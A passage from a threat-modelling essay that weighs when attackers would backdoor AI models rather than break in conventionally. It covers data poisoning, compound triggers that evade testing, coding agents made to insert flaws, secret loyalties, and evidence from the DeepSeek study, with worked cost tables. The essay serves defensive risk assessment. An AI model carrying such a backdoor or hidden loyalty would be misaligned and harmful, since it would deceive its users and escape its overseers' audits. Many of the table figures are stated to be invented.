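Suppose the engineer could also edit the loan records. That might work 80% of the time, but the database logs each change under the engineer's name, so the chance of getting caught is 50%. Editing the records is therefore worth $50,000. The backdoor is the better choice if the chance of getting caught with it is below about 35%.

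These numbers are invented, like the ring's, but they show how much changes once delivery costs nothing. The engineer's choice depends mainly on which method is easier to trace. If only one person trains the classifier, investigators who find the mark on a hundred forged pay slips will know whom to question, and the chance of getting caught could be far above 35%. The chance could be far below 35% if ten people can change the training data and nobody records who did. Banerjee and Aarne may be right to set aside criminal gangs that attack frontier models, but a company whose model controls payments should still consider fraud by the staff who train it.

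Other insiders act out of ideology, resentment or loyalty to a foreign government. An employee who wants to hurt the company after leaving can do it more simply by hiding a few lines of ordinary code that delete files on a set date. An insider recruited by a foreign government is more likely to want a backdoor, because that government can wait years for the result.

The legal penalty for tampering is uncertain in some cases. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, and prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. But Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the latter covers employees who alter a model using their legitimate access. Even if it doesn't, the lender's engineer could still go to prison for fraud.

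### Terrorist groups

Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to have little money and moderate skill at best, and so to rely on crude methods such as poisoning public datasets. A group might want a chatbot to favour its cause, or an American drone to ignore its vehicles.

An attempt using 250 documents, the number reported by Souly and colleagues, could cost as little as $250, and the threat of retaliation adds little risk for a group whose members an army is already trying to kill. But the chance of success is tiny, because the group has to hope that a military developer trains on its data. An attack that looks like a software fault also brings no publicity unless the group claims it and people believe the claim. "Moderately likely" is therefore plausible for attempts, but not for attacks that achieve anything.

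Banerjee and Aarne point out that AI could give such groups much better technical skills. Their example is a model that finds and exploits software flaws, which would help with a conventional intrusion at least as much as with a backdoor.

### What states would gain

States have money, skilled staff and time, and they can combine methods. In Banerjee's scenario, Chinese intelligence officers backdoor a coding agent so that it adds bugs to American software. They phish engineers at an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass the filters. The company takes nine months to discover the backdoor. The officers choose this method because every conventional break-in takes separate work, whereas one coding agent writes software for thousands of companies.

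The officers could also make the backdoor require two conditions at once, such as American code and a particular company's name. If each condition holds independently in one prompt in 1,000, both hold in one in a million, which is too rare for most tests to find.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet and Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems, to show that states would go to such lengths. Both were conventional attacks, so they are evidence of motive but not of a preference for backdoors in models. Closer precedents come from cryptography, where intelligence agencies have planted weaknesses in products and exploited them for decades.

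### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, which draws on internal histories from both agencies. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The rigged machines sometimes let American codebreakers decode in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency decoded came from these machines.

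By the formula, this was close to an ideal attack. The victims paid for the machines, so for years the owners made a profit even without counting the value of the intelligence. The agencies only had to intercept a customer's messages and never had to enter its network. They also required that each weakness pass the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if anyone found it. A neural backdoor could easily pass for a mistake, because people expect models to make them.

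The agencies had more trouble with the company's own staff. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. Another engineer later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't read messages encrypted with it, and the factory made 50 machines using the algorithm before managers noticed. A developer's staff can't read a backdoor in a model's weights as these engineers could read a circuit design, but they might still remove it by accident in the next round of training.

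The operation also missed its most important targets, the Soviet Union and China, which suspected the company's links to the West and never bought from it. A state that backdoors its own country's models may have the same problem, since its main rivals are the least likely to use them.

In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the rigging. The publicity led at least half a dozen countries to cancel or suspend their contracts. The BND judged the risk of exposure too great and sold its half of the company to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA continued the operation until 2018. Both agencies had the same weak machines and about the same chance of exposure, but Germany feared outrage among its European neighbours, so its L was higher. By the end, the easiest way to gain access had also changed. Nehring notes in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020)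 that American agencies were already working with digital communication providers.

### Dual EC and the Juniper incident

An agency that plants a weakness in a popular product wants to be the only one able to use it. The NSA calls this "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The best-known attempt is probably Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, a method the NSA designed for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. It became an American standard in 2006.

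Dual EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Whoever chooses the points can do so in a way that reveals a secret number d, with P = dQ. The generator holds a secret number s and outputs most of the digits of sQ. Someone who knows d can multiply this by d:

**d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP**

The generator calculates its next secret number from sP, so the eavesdropper can now predict everything it will produce, including encryption keys. Nobody knows a practical way to do this without d.

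In 2008 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to the software for its NetScreen firewalls, using its own Q. Bloomberg reports, citing Juniper employees, that the Pentagon had made the algorithm a condition of some contracts. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, which reconstructs the incident from dozens of versions of the software, explains that the generator revealed 30 of the 32 bytes an eavesdropper needed, leaving two that could be found by trying 65,536 possibilities. Nobody outside Juniper can tell whether anyone knew the d that matched Juniper's Q.

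In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The only other change needed was to a value used in a self-test, and the numbers still looked random to anyone without the new d. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years before announcing the problem in December 2015. Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

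The intruder replaced the public constant that corresponded to d, and so gained access to a product that the US government itself used. The mathematics of "nobody but us" still held, because nobody had to work out the original d. Crypto AG's owners also lost their exclusive access. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) states that Switzerland's own intelligence service learned from 1993 onward that the company was exporting weak devices, and Swissinfo reports that Switzerland benefited from the eavesdropping.

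### Whether a secret trigger keeps others out

A neural backdoor's trigger is harder to keep secret than Dual EC's d. The owner of d never has to reveal it, but an attacker has to show the trigger to the model every time they use the backdoor, so anyone who reads the model's logs or photographs the painted roof can copy it.

Other people may also find a different trigger that works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes how a trigger shifts the features that a backdoored classifier computes from its input. The shift is in a certain direction, into a region where the classifier always gives the attacker's answer. Many other changes to the input can cause the same shift, so training the model to ignore the original trigger may leave the backdoor usable with other triggers.

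The XZ Utils attacker avoided both problems by making the backdoor accept only commands with a valid digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor would do much the same in a neural network, but someone with the weights could find the added check. The backdoors that researchers make by fine-tuning respond to words, patterns or topics, which people can produce without a secret key.

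A backdoor that makes a model write flaws into code is even harder to keep exclusive, because anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it. A state that used one would put its own companies at risk if they used the same coding model. Limiting the backdoor to a rival's software reduces that risk, but products are sold across borders, as Juniper's firewalls were.

An intruder can also take over a model that already has a backdoor, although the existing backdoor may not help much. Juniper's intruder had to change only a few constants because Dual EC was already there, and creating the weakness from scratch would have taken many conspicuous changes. But someone who can overwrite a model's weights can add a new backdoor with a short fine-tuning run.

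### Developers acting for themselves or a government

A developer controls its own data, training and releases, so it is nearly certain to have the access it needs to plant a backdoor, and doing so costs it almost nothing. It also knows what later training the model will receive before release. Its main restraints are the law and concern for its reputation.

Many developers have simpler ways than a backdoor to get the same result. A company that runs its model as an online service can read what customers type, change the model's instructions or send chosen customers a different model. A government that wants those customers' secrets can order the company to hand over its records. The access test therefore rules out most backdoors in hosted models, but not in open-weight models. Once customers run a model on their own machines, the developer loses control of it, and a hidden behaviour in the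 weights may be the developer's only remaining way to influence it.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about executives, shows how large the penalty could be. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, much as a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over one group of these cars. If a developer stood to lose that much and had a 10% chance of exposure each year, its expected loss over five years would be about $6 billion, a risk that few commercial gains from a backdoor would justify.

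A government can change this calculation by making refusal worse for the developer than exposure. The government gets the intelligence, but most of the penalty for exposure falls on the developer, who loses customers. The government might therefore order a backdoor that it wouldn't want if it had to bear that penalty itself.

### What the DeepSeek study found

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the study people are most likely to cite as evidence of such a backdoor. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored each answer for security. In a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored, the scoring model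 identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained no sensitive description, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details was relevant to the coding tasks.

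The size of the effect is uncertain. There were only 250 answers for each description, so chance would typically move a 19% rate by two or three percentage points. The 8.2-point increase is well beyond that, but CrowdStrike seems to have picked the largest increase from many comparisons, so luck probably made the effect look bigger than it is.

gersonkroiz tried and failed to repeat the result in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Two of the sensitive descriptions produced no noticeable difference from a neutral one, either on 20 tasks run five times each or on 282 samples from an established security test. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because a hundred answers per description are too few to detect an eight-point rise reliably, and the scoring rated about 85% of even the neutral answers as vulnerable, which left little room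 for an increase. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

Even if the effect is real, several things suggest that nobody planned it:

- DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program. A saboteur would want the victim to receive the code.
- In one example for a bank in Tibet, the insecure code wasn't even valid, so it wouldn't have run.
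- An earlier CrowdStrike test found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. China has no obvious reason to single out that group's software for sabotage, but a model could easily learn to associate it with harm.

CrowdStrike also thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, an association that then spread to its code. By contrast, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic effect on security when it gave Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B descriptions of different users, though it varied demographic details instead of political ones.

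None of this rules out intent, because Crypto AG's owners also wanted their weaknesses to look like accidents. But a spy would gain little from flaws that appear in about one extra program in 12 and differ each time. The study is better evidence that suspicion of a backdoor can hurt a developer that never planted one. Lawfare remarks that anyone in corporate America would have to be brave to use DeepSeek after CrowdStrike's report.

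### Secret loyalties

An executive or a government might want a model to have a secret loyalty, rather than just write flawed code. The model could then favour one person in the advice it gives, the research it does or the candidates it recommends for a job. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who may be strongly tempted if their company's models suddenly become much more capable.

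*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that customers, regulators and the press may be able to restrain a model whose loyalties are public, but can't respond to loyalties they don't know about. It also points to a model already in use, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The example shows what favouring one person can look like, but not that anyone arranged it.

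A secret loyalty could outlast an ordinary backdoor. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. An attacker who acts earlier has to make the loyalty survive the rest of the developer's training.

Banerjee nevertheless thinks defenders may be able to deter such attacks. There are few plausible beneficiaries, perhaps 25 leaders and executives of most concern, so auditors can test a model for loyalty to each one. If they find a loyalty, its beneficiary is an obvious suspect, and the company can dismiss or prosecute whoever planted it. The attacker will probably need an AI system's help and will have to give it instructions in plain language, which monitors can read. Models from different developers are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so one model can check another's work.

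Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors usually missed a narrow loyalty even when they knew whom it favoured, although checking the training data worked better. Checking one developer's model against another's won't help much if one company gets far ahead, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will. Governments are also harder to punish than employees.

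For an executive, the cost C is close to zero, so deterrence requires qL to be greater than pB. If a loyalty has a 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of leading investigators to the executive, the loss from getting caught has to be more than twice the benefit of success. If defenders raise the chance of getting caught to 60%, the loss has to be only more than two-thirds of the benefit. Better detection matters more than harsher sentences here, because a court can take only the executive's money and freedom, and someone who hopes to control a government may value success far more than either.

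## Four worked assessments

The same calculation can work for a fraud ring or a spy agency, as long as it is clear which numbers are guesses. The attackers below and most of their odds are invented.

| Case | Goal | Best conventional route | Best backdoor route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criminal group, bank's fraud-scoring model | £700,000 from the bank | A bought login at a payments supplier | Break into the company that trains the model |
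| 2. State agency, open-weight coding model on a contractor's isolated network | A usable flaw in a military radio | Get into the isolated network and add the flaw | Alter the model before the contractor installs it |
| 3. State agency, widely used hosted coding model | Ways into 100 chosen companies | An insider hides malware in the coding tool's updates | An insider alters the model's training |
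| 4. State agency, object recognition in unconnected drones | 100 moving vehicles that the drones miss | Alter the drone's software at its maker | Supply poisoned training images |

Each case has low, middle and high values. The low column uses the plausible value of each input that is least favourable to the backdoor, so an easy intrusion belongs there, and the high column uses the most favourable. Both extremes are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. Each table uses a single payoff, since the break-even payoff shows how a different one would change the result. The last column gives the basis for each middle value, but the ranges are all assumed.

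### A criminal group and a bank's fraud-scoring model

A British bank scores every payment for signs of fraud and blocks the most suspicious. A criminal group has stolen the logins of 360 customers. UK Finance reports an average of about £2,770 per case of remote banking fraud, so the group would try to move about £1 million. Banks stop 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud, so the group would get about £300,000 without a backdoor. A backdoor that made all its payments look safe would add at most £700,000, and any other route would have to add as much to match it.

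The group could instead get a login at a company that connects banks to a payment system. In The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, an employee of C&M Software told police that he had sold his login to hackers for about $2,700. The hackers stole more than $100 million through PIX, Brazil's instant payment system. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix* describes a similar attack on Sinqia, which began with stolen credentials from an IT supplier's account. Sinqia's owner recovered some of the money, and the central bank suspended the company's access to PIX. Failed attempts rarely make the news, so these cases show how much a login can be worth but not how often the method works. The table uses the same 0.3 as the lender example.

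| Case 1 | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | £700,000 | £700,000 | £700,000 | UK Finance; 360 accounts assumed |
| Intrusion: chance of success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Lender example |
| Intrusion: cost | £10,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 | Lender example |
| Intrusion: expected penalty | £25,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 | Lender example |
| **Intrusion: net value** | **£315,000** | **£140,000** | **−£80,000** | |
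| Backdoor: access | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Same as the intrusion |
| Backdoor: implant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Lender example |
| Backdoor: survival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Fine-tuning tests, with a new model every six months assumed |
| Backdoor: trigger reached | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Assumed; the group writes the payment reference |
| Backdoor: effect obtained | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Assumed; the bank has other checks |
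| Backdoor: chance of success | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.253 | Product of the five links |
| Backdoor: cost | £60,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 break-in, £10,000 to build |
| Backdoor: expected penalty | £100,000 | £50,000 | £25,000 | Same as the intrusion |
| **Backdoor: net value** | **−£157,000** | **−£37,000** | **£132,000** | |
| Break-even payoff | None: intrusion always ahead | None: intrusion always ahead | None: backdoor always ahead | |

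Intrusion is clearly the better option in the middle column. In the high column, however, the payments supplier is hard to get into and the model's trainer is easy to get into, so the backdoor is the only route worth trying.

The backdoor passes the access test if a separate company trains the model and has no access to payments, as assumed in the table. It fails if the group has to break into the bank itself, because someone who can change the scoring model there can probably release blocked payments too.

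Stealing more accounts could reverse the answer. With the other middle values unchanged, the backdoor would need nearly 1,900 accounts instead of 360 to bring in £3.6 million and match the intrusion. Choosing richer accounts would help less. Fraud through online banking averages about £5,500 a case, compared with £1,700 through mobile apps, and at the higher figure the backdoor would add £1.4 million. All this assumes that the intruder's takings stay at £700,000, but the Brazilian thefts suggest they could be far larger.

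The group could also leave the scoring model alone and trick customers into sending the money themselves. Losses from such scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance says that customers who trust the person they are paying will probably pay whatever warnings they see. The average investment scam took about £14,900, so 47 of them would bring in £700,000.

A backdoor in a fraud-scoring model is worth more to an attacker when the model is better at catching fraud. Banks stopped 65% of attempted remote banking fraud in 2024, so a perfect backdoor would have added £650,000 to the group's takings that year. If banks stop 90% in future, it would add £900,000.

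### A state agency and a coding model on an isolated network

The agency wants a flaw in a military radio's software so that it can break into radios in the field. Assume this access is worth $50 million to the agency, seven to ten times what Crowdfense advertises for its most expensive iPhone exploit. The contractor writes the software on a network with no internet connection.

Such networks are harder to enter, but some are less isolated than they sound. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a group linked to China started with internet-connected machines at a large organisation and worked its way to a part of the network that had no direct internet connection. The group stayed there unnoticed for nearly a decade.

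A fully air-gapped network has no such path, so someone has to carry the malware in. SecurityWeek reports that the security company ESET analysed 17 sets of spying tools for air-gapped networks, spanning 15 years, and all of them used USB drives. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group's latest attempt, which involved five newly discovered programs. Two of them use removable drives, one to infect isolated machines and the other to carry commands in and data out. The group still depends on a person plugging the same drive into both the isolated network and a connected one.

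Five engineers working for two years would cost $2 million, and a Windows exploit at Crowdfense's price would add $1 million. The assumed probabilities are 0.7 for entering the contractor's connected network, 0.5 for crossing to the isolated one, 0.7 for adding the flaw unnoticed and 0.8 for exploiting it later. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of success of about 0.2.

Without the isolation, there would be no crossing step. The chance of success would be about 0.4, the cost might be $500,000, and the intrusion would be worth $17.5 million instead of $5 million. Isolation reduces the intrusion's value to the agency by $12.5 million, with $10 million due to the lower chance of success and $2.5 million due to the extra tools.

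A model, on the other hand, enters the isolated network because the contractor wants it there. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapped AI for defence and other sensitive work, partly because cloud providers can see everything their customers ask. But isolation does nothing about behaviour already in the model's weights.

There is good evidence that defence organisations use open-weight models, but no good evidence that these models contain backdoors. Lockheed Martin (2024) added Meta's Llama to an on-premises text-analysis tool that already had more than 40,000 users. The following month Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it would add IBM's Granite models, including their coding abilities, to tools used by more than 10,000 developers and engineers. Lockheed Martin's *Astris AI* offers other companies tools for building agents on open-weight models. NVIDIA's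 *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that Palantir, a data-analysis company, is bringing NVIDIA's open Nemotron models into air-gapped networks for the US government.

These examples also show why the agency's access is poor. The models come from large developers, so uploading an altered copy to a model hub would probably achieve nothing. The agency would have to tamper with the developer's release or with another company's adaptation of it. The contractor might not use open weights at all, since Lockheed Martin (2025) is also bringing Google's closed Gemini models into its isolated environments, starting with unclassified work.

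The backdoor is relatively easy to build. Mada altered five models, including one from the Granite family. But the agency needs a flaw that reviewers miss, rather than a harmless line. It is also doubtful that the backdoor would survive, because Palantir's customers can train the models on their own data and keep improving them during use.

| Case 2, money in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
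|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 50 | 50 | 50 | Assumed |
| Intrusion: chance of success | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Product of four assumed steps |
| Intrusion: cost | 1 | 3 | 10 | Salaries and one exploit |
| Intrusion: expected penalty | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10% of an assumed $20 million loss |
| **Intrusion: net value** | **18** | **5** | **−13.5** | |
| Backdoor: access | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Assumed |
| Backdoor: implant | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mada's result, lowered for a subtle flaw |
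| Backdoor: survival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Fine-tuning tests |
| Backdoor: trigger reached | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Assumed; the agency has to guess the radio's file names |
| Backdoor: effect obtained | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Backdoor: chance of success | 0.00002 | 0.0014 | 0.036 | Product of the five links |
| Backdoor: cost | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | Assumed; mostly the break-in at the developer |
| Backdoor: expected penalty | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 5% of the same loss |
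| **Backdoor: net value** | **−5** | **−1.9** | **1.1** | |
| Break-even payoff | None: intrusion always ahead | 15, where both routes lose money | 1,090, with the backdoor ahead below it | |

The backdoor is weakest on access and effect. The agency can't reach a program that runs only inside the isolated network, so a flaw is useful only if it ships in a finished radio, in code that an outside signal can reach. The agency also has to find the flaw, and since the model can't send information out of the network, that requires a captured radio or a stolen copy of the software. An intruder who adds a flaw by hand already knows what it is, which is why the chance of exploiting it is 0.8 for the intruder and only 0.1 for the backdoor. If the agency wanted the contractor's design documents instead, the backdoor would be useless without a second way to get them out.

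An agency that can alter the developer's release might put ordinary malware in it, and that malware could add the flaw to the contractor's source code. The backdoor therefore passes the access test only if the contractor accepts nothing but weights, in a format that can't run code, or scans everything else in the release well enough to stop the malware.

The range again includes both answers, because the intrusion may lose money against a true air gap. The chance of exploiting the flaw affects the middle result most, but even a certain exploit would leave the backdoor losing $1.3 million. If the agency also controlled the model's developer, access would be certain, and the backdoor would match the intrusion once the chance of exploiting the flaw reached 0.5.

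### A state agency with an insider at a coding model's developer

The agency has recruited an employee at the developer of a hosted coding model and wants access to 100 chosen companies, which it values at $5 million per company.

That value holds only for well-defended companies. i-Soon charged $55,000 for breaking into a ministry. At that price, 100 separate intrusions would cost $5.5 million, and the agency would have little reason to risk its insider.

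Peter Williams's case gives some idea of what an insider costs. He sold his employer's exploits to the Russian broker over three years and was also paid for "follow-on support", Infosecurity Magazine reports. The thefts cost the company $35 million, about 27 times the $1.3 million he had to forfeit. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he faces three years of supervised release after prison. The agency buying from an insider doesn't serve the sentence, so the risk of prison affects it mainly through the price the insider asks.

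An insider avoids several of the usual obstacles to planting a backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so only an insider can poison it. They cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Mada mentions a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 were enough to backdoor a coding model.

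A wider trigger increases both the payoff and the risk of discovery, so the two need separate estimates. This assessment assumes that the backdoor already works, the model writes ten flaws for each company, and there is a 30% chance that the agency can use at least one of them. As in the earlier example, someone traces one flaw in 1,000 back to the model. If this happens before the agency has used the flaws, companies check all their recent code and the agency gets nothing. One discovery in three leads investigators to the agency, which then loses $100 million.

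| Companies targeted | Gain without discovery | Chance of discovery | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15 million | 10% | $13.6 million | $3.2 million | $10.4 million |
| 100 | $150 million | 63% | $55.2 million | $21.1 million | $34.1 million |
| 1,000 | $1.5 billion | Almost 100% | $0.1 million | $33.3 million | −$33.3 million |

On these assumptions, the best number of companies to target is about 78. Beyond that, the risk added by each extra company outweighs its value. An agency that exploited each flaw as soon as the model wrote it would keep more of its gains and could target more companies. But it would have to find the flaws very quickly, often before the company had released the software.

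For 100 companies, the chance of no discovery is 37%. Multiplying this by the 30% chance of a usable flaw gives an 11% chance that the last step of the backdoor attack succeeds.

| Case 3, money in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 500 | 500 | 500 | Assumed |
| Intrusion: chance of success | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Intrusion: cost | 5 | 10 | 20 | A reduced SolarWinds staff |
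| Intrusion: expected penalty | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40% of an assumed $100 million loss |
| **Intrusion: net value** | **225** | **100** | **−30** | |
| Backdoor: access | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed; the insider is already in place |
| Backdoor: implant | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | As in case 2 |
| Backdoor: survival | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Assumed; the insider can replant it |
| Backdoor: trigger reached | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Assumed; customers supply their own file paths |
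| Backdoor: effect obtained | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.4 | Calculation above |
| Backdoor: chance of success | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.246 | Product of the five links |
| Backdoor: cost | 10 | 4 | 3 | Williams's payments, plus assumed building and operating costs |
| Backdoor: expected penalty | 40 | 20 | 10 | $15 million if the insider is caught, $5 million from the flaws |
| **Backdoor: net value** | **−49** | **−12** | **110** | |
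| Break-even payoff | None: intrusion always ahead | 94, where both routes lose money | None: backdoor always ahead | |

Malware in the coding tool's updates has the higher value in the middle column, even though investigators are twice as likely to identify the agency. It gives the agency direct access to customers' machines, as the SolarWinds updates did, whereas a flaw in a customer's product might not provide a way in. The updates reach all the customers, so the backdoor has no advantage in reach here.

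The answer depends mostly on what else the insider can access. Someone who can change the coding tool can send out malware, and someone who can read customers' traffic can copy their code and any passwords in it. In both cases the backdoor fails the access test. It passes for an engineer who handles only training data, because that engineer can do neither.

If the malware's chance of success falls below 0.1, the intrusion isn't worth attempting. Even then, the agency wouldn't choose the backdoor on the middle values, because the backdoor loses $12 million. To break even, it would need about twice the chance of a usable flaw, 0.22 instead of 0.11. The high column, in which the backdoor is worth $110 million, combines a very capable insider with a developer that guards its software much better than its training data.

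### A state agency and an opponent's drones

The drones use a camera and an object-recognition model to find vehicles, and have no radio link in flight. The agency wants 100 vehicles to go unrecognised in the first week of a war, and values this at $1 million per vehicle. The vehicles have to keep moving, so they can't be hidden in garages or under nets.

Banerjee and Aarne use almost the same example, a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, then fails to engage. They think states may be particularly keen on military targets like this.

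A conventional attacker would break into the drone manufacturer and alter the drone's software so that it ignores marked vehicles. The chance of success is about 0.05 if we assume a 0.2 chance of getting in, 0.5 of passing code review, 0.6 that the altered version is still in use when war starts, and 0.9 each for the drone detecting the marker and responding as intended. An attacker using a backdoor would instead supply images for training the model, through a front company or a bribed labeller.

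| Case 4, money in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 | Assumed |
| Intrusion: chance of success | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Product of five assumed steps |
| Intrusion: cost | 1 | 3 | 10 | As in case 2 |
| Intrusion: expected penalty | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% of an assumed $10 million loss |
| **Intrusion: net value** | **18** | **0** | **−13** | |
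| Backdoor: access | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Same as the break-in |
| Backdoor: implant | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Traffic-sign experiments, lowered for unknown training |
| Backdoor: survival | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Assumed; the war may be years away |
| Backdoor: trigger reached | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed; distance, dust and camera angle |
| Backdoor: effect obtained | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Assumed; other sensors may find the vehicle |
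| Backdoor: chance of success | 0.0004 | 0.022 | 0.239 | Product of the five links |
| Backdoor: cost | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Assumed; a front company and images |
| Backdoor: expected penalty | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% of the same loss |
| **Backdoor: net value** | **−4** | **1.2** | **23.5** | |
| Break-even payoff | None: intrusion always ahead | 145, with the backdoor ahead below it | None: backdoor always ahead | |

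The backdoor comes out slightly ahead in the middle column, but the table as a whole includes results favoring each option. Raising the intrusion's chance of success from 5% to slightly over 6% would reverse the middle column's result. So would a payoff above $145 million, because the intrusion is more likely to succeed. With a payoff below about $45 million, the backdoor loses money too.

The backdoor's chance of survival is the input most worth investigating, because the backdoor has negative expected value if that chance falls from 0.4 to below 0.18. Ground crews have to update an unconnected drone by hand, so an old model may stay in service for years, but a war gives the drone's owner plenty of new images and a strong reason to retrain. The agency can't query the model to check whether the backdoor still works. It would have to capture a drone, or paint the marker on its vehicles without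 knowing whether it will work.

An image supplier passes the access test because supplying images gives it no control over the drone's software. A member of the drone maker's software team fails because they could get the same result more reliably with a few lines of code.

The agency could also paint a pattern that fools the unaltered model, and it would need no access to do so. If this cost $1 million and carried no penalty, it would beat the backdoor even if it hid only 2.3% of the vehicles. The patches RAND tested stopped working above about 100 feet, so the pattern might not hide even that many, but an attack drone comes much closer than a surveillance aircraft.

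### Cheaper intrusion and better detection

AI is likely to change both the cost of an intrusion and the chance of finding a backdoor. In the first two cases below, break-ins cost a tenth as much, including any that the backdoor requires. In the other two, defenders are twice as good at detecting backdoors, which halves the backdoor's survival and doubles the expected penalty. All the starting values come from the middle columns.

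| Case | Change | Intrusion: net value | Backdoor: net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bank | Break-ins ten times cheaper | £140,000 to £158,000 | −£37,000 to −£19,000 |
| 2. Isolated network | Break-ins ten times cheaper | $5 million to $7.7 million | −$1.9 million to −$1.2 million |
| 3. Hosted coding model | Backdoor detection twice as good | $100 million, unchanged | −$12 million to −$38 million |
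| 4. Drones | Backdoor detection twice as good | $0, unchanged | $1.2 million to −$0.4 million |

In the bank case, the gap between the routes stays the same, because both start with a £20,000 break-in and both save £18,000. In case 2, if breaking into the model's developer accounts for $800,000 of the backdoor's $1 million cost, the intrusion saves more than the backdoor, but the saving matters less than the chance to try again. A second attempt after a failure, at the same odds, would raise the intrusion's value from $7.7 million to $13.9 million. A second attempt would not help an agency facing a true air gap. In the high column, the intrusion would still lose $4.5 million, because its poor odds and the risk of exposure matter more than the price of the tools.

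Better detection reverses the assessment only in the drone case, where the agency would have no reason to attempt either route. It also makes a wide trigger less attractive in case 3. If someone traced two of every 1,000 flaws to the model instead of one, the best number of companies to target would fall from about 78 to 28, and the value of a working backdoor from $36 million to $10 million.

None of these changes reverses the result in a high column. Even with detection twice as good, the backdoor in the hosted model would be worth $39 million in that column, while the intrusion would lose $30 million. If defenders also became twice as good at catching malicious updates, halving that route's chance of success and doubling its penalty, its middle value would drop from $100 million to a loss of $15 million, and the agency would do better not to use its insider.

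## Checking an assessment and choosing defences

Many of the numbers in the four cases were guesses, and an assessment based on guesses can look precise and still be badly wrong. A reader can spot signs of most serious errors without redoing the arithmetic.

### Errors that change the answer

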